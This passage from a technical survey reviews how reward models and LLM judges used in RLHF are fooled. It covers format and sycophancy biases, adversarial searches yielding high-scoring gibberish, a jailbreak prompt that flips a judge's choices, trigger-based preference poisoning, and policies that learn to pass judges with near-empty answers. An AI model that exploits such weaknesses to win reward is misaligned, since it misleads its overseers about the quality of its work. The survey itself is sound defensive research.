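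Some edits had almost no effect; extra spaces around punctuation lowered no model's result by more than about two points. Paraphrasing, however, took one 8-billion-parameter classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, from 91% to 75%. Replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets took a 70-billion-parameter generative model from 92% to 59%.

The maths result shows how a benchmark can hide a weakness. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always has it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could get every pair right just by favouring the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the same Skywork classifier fell from over 95% to 73%, the largest fall among the ten models. Most of the others lost between 5 and 19 points, but InternLM2-20B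 lost nothing, so at least some of the accuracy came from the content of the solutions.

One edit to code adds the comment `# bad` after each line of the correct program and `# good` after each line of the incorrect one. Comments don't affect what a program does, yet eight of the ten models scored the incorrect program higher more often than not, and the lowest accuracy was 10%. When both programs had `# bad` comments, accuracy changed by seven points or less for eight of the models. The misleading labels are a somewhat unfair test, because placing them requires knowing the right answer, but a policy that learned to praise its own code would exploit the same weakness.

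Models also differed in which edits lowered their accuracy. One well-known jailbreak prompt, a text meant to talk a language model out of refusing, cut the accuracy of one 70-billion-parameter generative model from 91% to 8%, so that it nearly always picked the harmful answer over the refusal. Another generative model of the same size only fell from 92% to 89%. For 18 of the 28 edits, the classifier that was most accurate before the edit was no longer the most accurate after it.

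The problem may be even worse than changes in ranking suggest. Wu and colleagues found edits that left the ranking mostly intact but changed the scores a lot, and training methods such as PPO use the scores.

### Edits that make an answer worse

The most detailed recent test of sensitivity is RewardHackBench, introduced in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) and built mainly from legal and compliance questions. (This is Shuang Liu. The Liu of *RM-Bench* is Yantao Liu.) Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to contain one specific flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The flawed versions average 1.01 times the length of the originals, so length bias alone cannot explain much of a model's preference between them. The benchmark also includes 419 general-purpose pairs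 from an older benchmark, for a total of 1,203 pairs in 13 categories.

The eight open reward models they tested, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Size was a poor guide, since the 20-billion-parameter model came behind one with 3 billion. The averages hide very large differences between types of flaw:

| Flaw in the edited answer | Lowest of the eight models | Highest |
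|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the wrong party | 87.1% | 100% |
| Reasoning bent towards what the user wants | 51.4% | 98.6% |
| Invented court cases | 33.9% | 98.4% |
| Answer to a similar but different question | 44.8% | 90.3% |
| One element of a legal test missing | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| Hedges removed | 21.4% | 77.1% |

Six of the models caught every reversed burden of proof, but they did much worse when the edit removed something. Removing hedges means deleting words like "likely" or "in most cases" so that the conclusion reads as certain, which in law often makes it false. GRM-Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored the sound answer higher in only 21.4% of these pairs, and another model did so in 40%. Of all 13 categories, the two omission flaws at the bottom of the table have the lowest scores for the best-performing model. A plausible reason is that a missing caveat leaves no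 visible error in the text.

A developer who trained a policy on GRM-Llama-3.2 would be paying it, most of the time, to sound more certain than the law allows.

### How the biases get into the data

Most of these failures fit known biases towards long answers, lists and headings, agreement with the user, and a confident tone. A reward model learns from people's choices, so those choices are the natural place to look for the cause. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for four reward models trained on the same data. They counted how often annotators had chosen answers with a given feature, then rewrote answers to exaggerate that feature and compared the models' scores with new human judgements.

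Format has the clearest trail. When only one of two answers in the training data was structured as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. That doesn't sound like much, but the training loss can turn it into something close to a fixed rule. Suppose the two answers are equally good apart from the list. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when a list adds

$$\log\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

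to the score. Annotators would still pick the plain answer about a third of the time. A reward model with that bonus would score the list higher every time, and a policy could collect the bonus on every answer it writes. For jargon, which annotators chose 54.4% of the time, the bonus would be only 0.18, but the ranking of otherwise equal answers would be just as one-sided.

The models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, but their preference differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, the average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The models' format bias therefore largely reflects human preferences, while their bias towards jargon goes well beyond them.

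The four models scored the padded version higher 60.1% of the time, a much weaker effect than for lists. The length bias comes partly from the data, since Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that length and preference labels are correlated in preference datasets.

*RM-Bench* tests the effects of length and formatting together. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The reward model with the best overall result scored the correct answer higher 89.0% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the incorrect answer had the richer style. In the last condition, its accuracy was 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code, so style usually outweighed correctness in those two domains. One of the top twenty models had the opposite bias and did better when the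 correct answer was plainer.

Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, in a well-known 2023 paper. The usual explanation is that annotators reward answers that agree with them. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that general-purpose language models acting as judges chose sycophantic rewrites 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose them about 50% of the time. Their reward models favored these rewrites about as often as people did. Replacing human labels with labels from such a judge could therefore make a reward model more sycophantic.

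The bias towards confidence has the least certain origin. Shuang Liu and colleagues measure its effect without tracing it to training data. Annotators who cannot check a claim may well take certainty as a sign of knowledge, but this is conjecture. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly guess that annotators may penalise vague answers less because they are hard to prove wrong.

### Training a reward model to ignore the edits

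If preference data teaches a reward model the wrong habits, different training might undo them. Wu and colleagues paraphrased every answer in their training set with another language model and penalised the reward model for scoring the two versions differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, which they set to 10. They compared the resulting model with a standard one trained on the same data. The table gives accuracy before and after the *reWordBench* edits (the drops were calculated from unrounded figures).

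| Category | Standard model | Drop | Regularised model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% → 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% → 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% → 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% → 69.1% | 15.8 |

The drops in accuracy shrank in every category, by about half for chat. Part of the reduction reflects a lower starting point, since the regularised model lost between 1.7 and 5.7 points of accuracy on unedited inputs. The penalty makes some loss likely, because the easiest way to satisfy it is to give all answers similar scores. Even so, the regularised model was 3 to 4 points more accurate than the unregularised one after the edits in three categories. On safety it was less accurate both before and after the edits, so the smaller drop there is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues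 suggest that their training data had too few safety examples, though it had no maths or code either.

On hard chat, the penalty surprisingly helped more with other edits than with paraphrasing. The drop from all the other edits fell from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the drop from paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4). Adding the paraphrases as extra training data without the penalty helped less.

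The regularised model was also more useful for choosing answers. A language-model judge preferred its results to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons, both with best-of-64 selection and with a policy fine-tuned on the selected answers. Both methods depend only on the ranking of answers. PPO also needs the scores to be spread out, as Razin and colleagues showed, so a penalty that pulls scores together could slow it down. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

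In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's content, in which case the penalty teaches the reward model to ignore something that matters. They train for both sensitivity and invariance. For sensitivity, a language model rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to rank the two versions. For invariance, they pair two answers with an unrelated question. Neither is a useful reply, so the training label is a tie, and the loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

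With a 9-billion-parameter base model, this raised average RewardBench accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%, so a reward model can be made more robust without losing ordinary accuracy. On the paper's own reconstruction of *reWordBench*, the model outperformed its competitors on 21 of 23 edits. It still lost 19.8% of its accuracy under the edits, compared with 21.5% for the strongest competitor. Most of its advantage on edited answers therefore comes from its higher accuracy before the edits.

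### Editing the reward head

Shuang Liu and colleagues change the reward model's last layer instead of retraining the model. In the reward models they study, this layer computes the score as $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, and $w$, the reward head, is a list of weights. If a kind of flaw always moves $h$ in roughly the same direction, changing $w$ can stop the model from rewarding that movement.

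HARVE, their method, begins with the three or four legal categories on which a model does worst. In each, it takes the training pairs where the flawed answer scored higher, averages the difference in $h$ between the flawed and the sound answers, and scales the result to length one. These averages span a subspace, and $P$ is the matrix that projects onto it. The new reward head is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

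In a made-up two-dimensional case, $w = (3, 4)$, the flaw's direction is $(1, 0)$, and removing the hedges from an answer moves $h$ by $(1, -0.2)$. Under the original model, the score rises by $3 - 0.8 = 2.2$. With $\alpha = 1$, the first weight becomes zero and the score falls by 0.8. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the first weight becomes −0.75 and the score falls by 1.55. Shuang Liu and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ from 1.1 to 2.5, all above 1, so their edited models penalise movement in these directions.

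According to the paper's results table, the edit raised the average rate of correct choices on the targeted categories from about 62% to 86%, though the paper's text gives a smaller average gain of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning on the same examples reached only about 70%, but that was a light run on fewer than a thousand pairs, and a longer one might have done better. The effect on the other categories was small, with five models improving and three losing up to 1.9 points.

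They also report gains on the hard part of *RM-Bench*. These average about 5 points by the same table, but half of that average comes from one model that gained 20.7. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because they considered *RM-Bench* results when choosing $\alpha$.

In a follow-up experiment, they estimated a general "style" direction by comparing the longest and shortest sound answers, then removed only that direction. Accuracy on the targeted categories did not improve (−0.8 points on average). Removing only the part of each flaw's direction unrelated to style raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. Correcting for length and polish alone would therefore have missed most of the bias.

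HARVE needs access to the model's weights and examples of each flaw. Nobody has yet trained a policy against an edited model, and a policy could learn during training to exploit flaws in directions that the edit did not change.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts robustness

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score, and the boxed answers in RewardBench show one way this can go wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, built mostly from new prompts by real users. Most questions have one correct answer among four, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The benchmark also tests invariance across correct answers. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring "red" over "green".

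Across 113 reward models, scores on the new benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers those models picked in best-of-16 selection. The link was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models and found that very low scores tended to predict poor policies, but that models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some reward models with top scores barely helped because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They report the best checkpoint from each run, so their comparison gives little information about how soon each reward model would have led to overoptimisation.

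A benchmark that tests for style bias may predict policy performance somewhat better. Yantao Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between *RM-Bench* results and the performance of PPO-trained policies, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. The higher figure is based on only four reward models and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.07). Among these four, the models with less style bias also produced policies that relied less on style.

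A good result on one robustness benchmark may not carry over to another. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 had the best average of the eight models on RewardHackBench, but its performance fell the most when Wu and colleagues swapped the format of maths answers.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of several sizes. It found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy, and that susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. Answers kept getting longer with its 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length stayed fairly stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) used two generative reward models with similar results on three benchmarks to supervise separate RLHF runs. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving, while the other's performance collapsed across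 general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

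## Searching automatically for answers that fool a reward model

Unlike the fixed edits in *reWordBench*, an automatic search needs a way to tell that a high-scoring answer is actually bad, and asking people about every candidate would be far too slow. Bukharin and colleagues treat a high-scoring answer as bad if a second reward model gives it a very low score. Their method, Adv-RM, then trains a better reward model using the answers it finds.

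### How Adv-RM attacks

Call the reward model under attack the target, $R_1$, and the other one the comparison model, $R_2$. Bukharin and colleagues rescale both so that scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1. They then use reinforcement learning to train an attack policy, which starts out as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model, on the problem

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

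where $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the ordinary model's answers to prompt $x$. In training, an answer above the threshold earns $R_1-\lambda R_2$. An answer below it earns its target score minus a large constant, so the policy has to clear the threshold before anything else pays.

The weight $\lambda$ is large, between 8 and 12. Suppose the target model scores a rambling answer 5 and a badly broken one 1, while the comparison model scores them 1 and −2. The unweighted gap between the models' scores is bigger for the rambling answer (4 against 3), even though both models score it above average. With $\lambda = 10$, the rambling answer earns −5 and the broken one earns 21. Weighting the two models equally cut the attack's success rate on its training prompts from 92.9% to 16.4%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

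Two reward models trained on similar data should mostly agree about answers like those in the data, so a large gap between their scores suggests an unusual answer. If one of the models also scores that answer very low, it is probably poor. To make this inference more reliable, Bukharin and colleagues keep an attack answer only if its gap is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the normal gap for the ordinary model's answers.

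They still need a better measure of quality to check whether the attack worked. By the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if the target scores the attack answer above an ordinary one while the gold reward ranks them the other way round. Two similar answers can meet that by chance, so there is also a strict criterion:

$$Z_{R_1}(y)>0\quad\text{and}\quad Z_{\text{gold}}(y)<-1.96$$

Here $Z$ counts standard deviations above or below the average for the ordinary model's answers. The target must score the answer above average while the gold reward puts it near the very bottom. (Bukharin and colleagues call this the bottom 5%. For a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%.)

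### What the attack found

In the synthetic tests, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and the targets had 8 billion parameters. The table gives success rates on test prompts.

| Method | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing words with synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
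| Training an ordinary policy on the target for too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |

Word substitution did badly despite many more attempts per prompt. It was designed to flip a classifier's output with small changes, which rarely make an answer much worse.

The last row matters more for RLHF. That policy trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, yet most of its answers were still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting. Adv-RM therefore found flaws that ordinary training of that length had mostly not reached. This supports the earlier caution against treating an attacker's success as a forecast of what a policy will do.

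Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading public reward models. Four human annotators judged 50 pairs for each method, and two large language models judged a bigger set.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

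Their headline figure of over 80% fairly summarizes the human column, to within about a point. The 24% is harder to explain. Attack answers may fool a language-model judge too, as Bukharin and colleagues suggest, and an attack counted only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders. The human figures are probably more reliable for this kind of test, though 50 pairs leave a margin of error of several points.

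The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to answers without punctuation. These weaknesses don't look much like the familiar biases towards length, lists or flattery. They were also mostly specific to one reward model. Attacks involving the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

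### Training on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues then turn the successful attacks into training data. They pair each attack answer with an ordinary answer that the target scored above average, and label the attack answer as rejected. Nobody checks these labels by hand, which is acceptable only because the attack so rarely produces a good answer. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attack answers resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

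In RLHF on real preference data, policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. In the synthetic setting, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit is a later and gentler decline. The later decline helps because the peak is hard to detect without a gold reward; a developer who could stop every run at its peak would gain little. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed (83.3% to 84.0%), and the whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

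### When disagreement means something

Adv-RM uses disagreement between reward models to find bad answers. The more common approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and lower the reward wherever they disagree. Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.70 for attack answers but only −0.05 for ordinary ones.

The likely reason is that the two reward models in this test differ only in their random seeds. On ordinary answers, their disagreements are small and come from random variation in training that is unrelated to quality. Attack answers cover a much wider range, and the large gaps occur where one reward model has badly misjudged the answer. The −0.70 may also somewhat overstate how well disagreement identifies bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol for both the plain gap and the weighted difference $R_1-\lambda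 R_2$. If the correlation uses the weighted version, a high value mostly means that the comparison model gave a low score, and part of the correlation reflects that model's ability to spot bad answers.

A penalty on disagreement should therefore add noise to the reward while the policy still writes ordinary answers, and start to help once it has moved away from them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of $k$ reward models:

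$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{UWO}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i)$$

UWO stands for uncertainty-weighted optimisation. The scores below are made up, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and sound | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Off-topic, overrated by one model | 4.0, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −1.25 |
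| Padded list, overrated by all three | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the sound one, while the two conservative rules rank the off-topic answer last. None of the rules detects the padded list, because the three models give it similar scores.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one pessimistic reward, $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty and the average runs over the possible scores $r$ of one answer. This reward approaches the mean score when $\beta$ is very large and the worst-case score when $\beta$ is very small. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives UWO, the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

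Coste and colleagues repeated Leo Gao's synthetic experiment with open models and ensembles of five reward models, and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, they saw no overoptimisation under either conservative rule, even at 12,500 samples, whereas the mean did overoptimise on the noisy labels. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of weight 0.01 removed the rest without visibly reducing performance, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 and lost performance. As expected from the two correlations, the variance within the ensemble on noisy labels grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% under UWO, so UWO's penalty was acting on answers where the disagreement had become large.

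This looks like a solved problem until one tries it on human labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and size, from five separate pretraining runs with five rounds of fine-tuning each. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet two from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Those with a shared pretraining run agreed more, including about answers that the others scored much lower. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed, like the one Coste and colleagues used, therefore misses many errors that its members inherit from the same base model. (There is also a technical trap. The usual loss lets each reward model add its own constant to all scores for a prompt, which makes a minimum across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fix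 this with an extra term that pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero.)

Ensembles from different pretraining runs did best. On summaries, best-of-64 selection with the largest of these reward models beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. But RLHF still produced reward hacking, in forms that every member of the ensemble rewarded. An assistant trained for helpfulness began to answer about half of all prompts with a list, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which is one way to avoid numerical errors.

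Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles show uncertainty well for borderline cases but poorly far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, but the policy converges on whatever bias the members share. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead measures distance directly, penalising answers whose internal features lie far from those of the starting model's answers. This could in principle catch a shared error, but like the KL penalty, it can also penalise a policy for being unusual in a good way.

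Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM also misses answers that both reward models overrate. The attack policy gets no reward for finding them.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The Adv-RM policy can also learn only from what it samples, and a fluent language model almost never samples pure gibberish. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) get around this by altering the policy's output before the reward model scores it. A language model outputs a sequence of numbers, each standing for a token (a word or part of one). Zhang and colleagues swap every number for another according to a fixed table and decode the result. The policy still writes ordinary text, but the reward model receives gibberish. The policy's reward is the reward model's score, with no KL penalty, and the policy gradually learns which ordinary text turns into high-scoring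 gibberish.

The researchers tried two tables. One shuffles the vocabulary at random, and the other keeps the token IDs but decodes them with a different model family's vocabulary, which scrambles the text just as well. Neither requires the reward model's weights or a comparison model. The researchers trained on 10,000 real user prompts, then sampled eight outputs for each of 100 new prompts and compared their scores with those of GPT-5's answers.

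| | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B: mean score | Beats the GPT-5 answer | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B: mean score | Beats the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Another model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The Llama version ranked first among the reward models tested on *RewardBench 2*. The outputs that beat GPT-5 are clearly not answers, but repeated fragments of code and scraps of several languages. Random tokens score below zero, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the high scores. Before training, the shuffled outputs averaged −18.2 and beat GPT-5 about 1% of the time, so nearly all of the later success came from the search.

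The reward can also change abruptly with length. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the other-vocabulary outputs, the Llama model scored them at about 7 at 1,792 tokens and more than 30 at 2,048. A developer who scored only the first part of such a text would have seen nothing alarming.

The scores for this gibberish come from how the network extrapolates to text unlike anything in its training, rather than from anyone having preferred it. Correcting human biases in the preference data would therefore presumably not change them. Padding and flattery are different because they resemble things people like, so one can trace them to the preference data and try to correct it.

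An ordinary RLHF run is very unlikely to produce such text, however. Suppose the starting model gives each of 2,048 such tokens a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always wrote texts of this kind would be at a KL distance of about 14,000. Even with a penalty weight of 0.01, it would lose 141 points to the penalty and gain only 26 over the GPT-5 answers. Repetition would reduce the penalty, because language models predict repeated strings well, but the policy would still have to generate the nonsense by chance first. The danger is more direct where an outsider can submit text to a reward model, for example one that ranks or filters content.

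### Two other ways to find and repair failures

Adv-RM searches only for bad answers that score too high. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also search for good answers that score too low, and they need no second reward model. To find an underrated good answer, they start with a policy that already behaves well and take its five most likely next tokens. They choose among these by how low the reward model scores the text so far, with a term for fluency, and repeat until the answer is complete. To find an overrated bad answer, they use a policy trained on reversed preferences and steer it towards high scores instead. In each case, the policy is supposed to keep the answer good or bad while the steering pushes its score the wrong way.

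Pathmanathan and Huang run this search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already finds easiest, since earlier work suggests that these influence it most. They keep the variants that reverse the ranking, add them to the training data with corrected labels and retrain from scratch. The new reward models lost less accuracy on average when test answers contained padding, repetition or misspellings, but did slightly worse with capitalised words. On unedited answers, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs each, that is three and nine extra mistakes, which could easily be chance. Retraining from scratch mattered because fine-tuning the old reward model on the new pairs alone left its accuracy at 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim general robustness, and say that no search through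 possible texts is likely to find every failure.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ask whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. They edit a rejected answer step by step until the reward model scores it above the preferred one. The edits are typos and word swaps, token swaps chosen with the reward model's gradients, or plausible substitutes suggested by another language model. They also insert unrelated sentences into good answers and count the attack as successful if the score rises at all.

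Most of their defences add a penalty to the usual loss whenever an edited answer $\tilde y$ outscores the original $y$:

$$w\cdot\max\big(0,\ r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The combined version uses typos, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the network's numerical representation of the text. The table shows success rates against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with the average number of edits in brackets.

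| Training | Typos and word swaps | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible substitutes | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Against typos only | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Against insertions only | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Defending against one attack protects only partly against another. Protection carried over even less in the search-engine models that Tamber and colleagues also tested, where defences against edits often gave no protection against insertions. Training on paraphrases, which helped on *reWordBench*, protected so little that they left it out of their training mix. Using a larger reward model doesn't replace these defences. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, the 3-billion-parameter model was harder to fool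 with edits than the 8-billion-parameter one.

They then ran RLHF with 8-billion-parameter reward models. The stronger setting of the combined training slightly raised the loss on held-out comparisons, from 0.157 to 0.158, while the medium setting lowered it to 0.154, so a developer going by that loss would have rejected the stronger setting. But a language-model judge preferred the stronger setting's policy to the one from the ordinary reward model, by 46.5% to 42.5% with one KL penalty and 45.8% to 38.9% with another. It found no significant difference between the stronger and medium settings. The policies also stayed closer to their starting point. The gains are modest and a difference of 0.001 in loss is small, so the experiment mainly adds to the evidence that held-out accuracy is a weak guide to how a reward model will behave in training.

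### Corrupted preference data

An attacker who can contribute to the preference data can plant a flaw with false comparisons instead of searching for one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers comparisons that teach a reward model to prefer harmful answers whenever a chosen trigger appears in the prompt. Poisoning may require very little data. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which 0.5% of poisoned data planted a hidden behaviour in a policy trained directly on comparisons, and others that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% at random and still got usable reward models, so which labels are wrong evidently matters a great deal. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also distinguishes targeted flips from ordinary annotation noise, and notes that an attacker has trouble predicting how a flipped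 label will affect the final policy. A success reward isn't exposed to this attack because it uses no preference labels.

### What it means to survive an attack

Tamber and colleagues show that measured robustness depends heavily on how extensively the attack searches. They attacked a search-engine model with typos and word swaps, before and after training it against such edits. A search of up to 128 steps succeeded 72% of the time before the training and 9% after it. With up to 512 steps and a wider search, the figures were 99.7% and 78%. The training made successful attacks harder to find, but the smaller search overstated its effect by stopping too early. The number of edits an attack needs is therefore often more informative than its success rate.

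Adv-RM's failure after two rounds calls for the same caution, since it shows only that this attack policy, from this starting point and with this comparison model, no longer found answers that the target overrated. The policy could never have found errors common to both reward models, or gibberish of the kind that Zhang and colleagues produced. They propose adversarial training on their own examples as future work but have not tested it.

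A reward model can still be useful for training even if an attack on it succeeds. Plausible substitutions still beat the combined defence in 97% of cases at 3 billion parameters, yet at 8 billion the same kind of training produced slightly better policies. In RLHF, a policy gets only a few samples per prompt and a penalty for straying, whereas the attack makes 512 rounds of edits to one bad answer, choosing each edit from 256 candidates. A defence that only makes flaws harder to reach may therefore be enough for a training run of ordinary length.

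## Exploiting checks of the final answer in maths and code

Most problems in mathematics and programming have answers that developers can check, so they can reward a policy for being right instead of for pleasing a labeller. This avoids the biases towards lists, flattery and confidence that reward models pick up from preference data. But checks accept some wrong answers, and a policy can learn to produce those. Some of these failures occur because the checker is a learned model. Others would occur even with a perfect checker, because it checks only the final answer or runs only a few tests.

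### A learned verifier and the limit of search

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3, one as a generator and one as a verifier. They trained the generator on about 7,500 grade-school problems and stopped after two passes because its solutions were becoming too alike. They then trained the verifier for one pass on the generator's solutions to predict, after every token, the chance that the final answer would be right. Every token in a solution has the same label, so the labels don't show where a mistake occurred. Predicting after every token still delayed overfitting compared with making a single prediction at the end, although dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, closed most of the gap.

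A 6-billion-parameter generator, with a verifier of the same size choosing among 100 of its solutions, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. A side experiment by Cobbe and colleagues suggests why accuracy fell beyond about 400 samples. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which they take as a sign that the verifier often relies on coarse heuristics rather than checking the argument thoroughly. A large enough search finds unusual solutions, on which heuristics that work for typical ones can fail.

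Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer helped, because a wrong solution that fools the verifier by chance then wins only if others share its answer. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. The accuracy figures are now out of date. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), three open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters get about 97% of these grade-school problems right by a simple vote among four samples.

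### Judges that accept an empty answer

Many developers now check final answers with a language model judge, which reads the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and outputs yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because of such a judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

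They then tried ten such responses, including a colon and a single blank space, on five sets of problems. The table shows the share each judge accepted.

| Judge | Average | Worst combination of response and problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM, 7B (trained to resist) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

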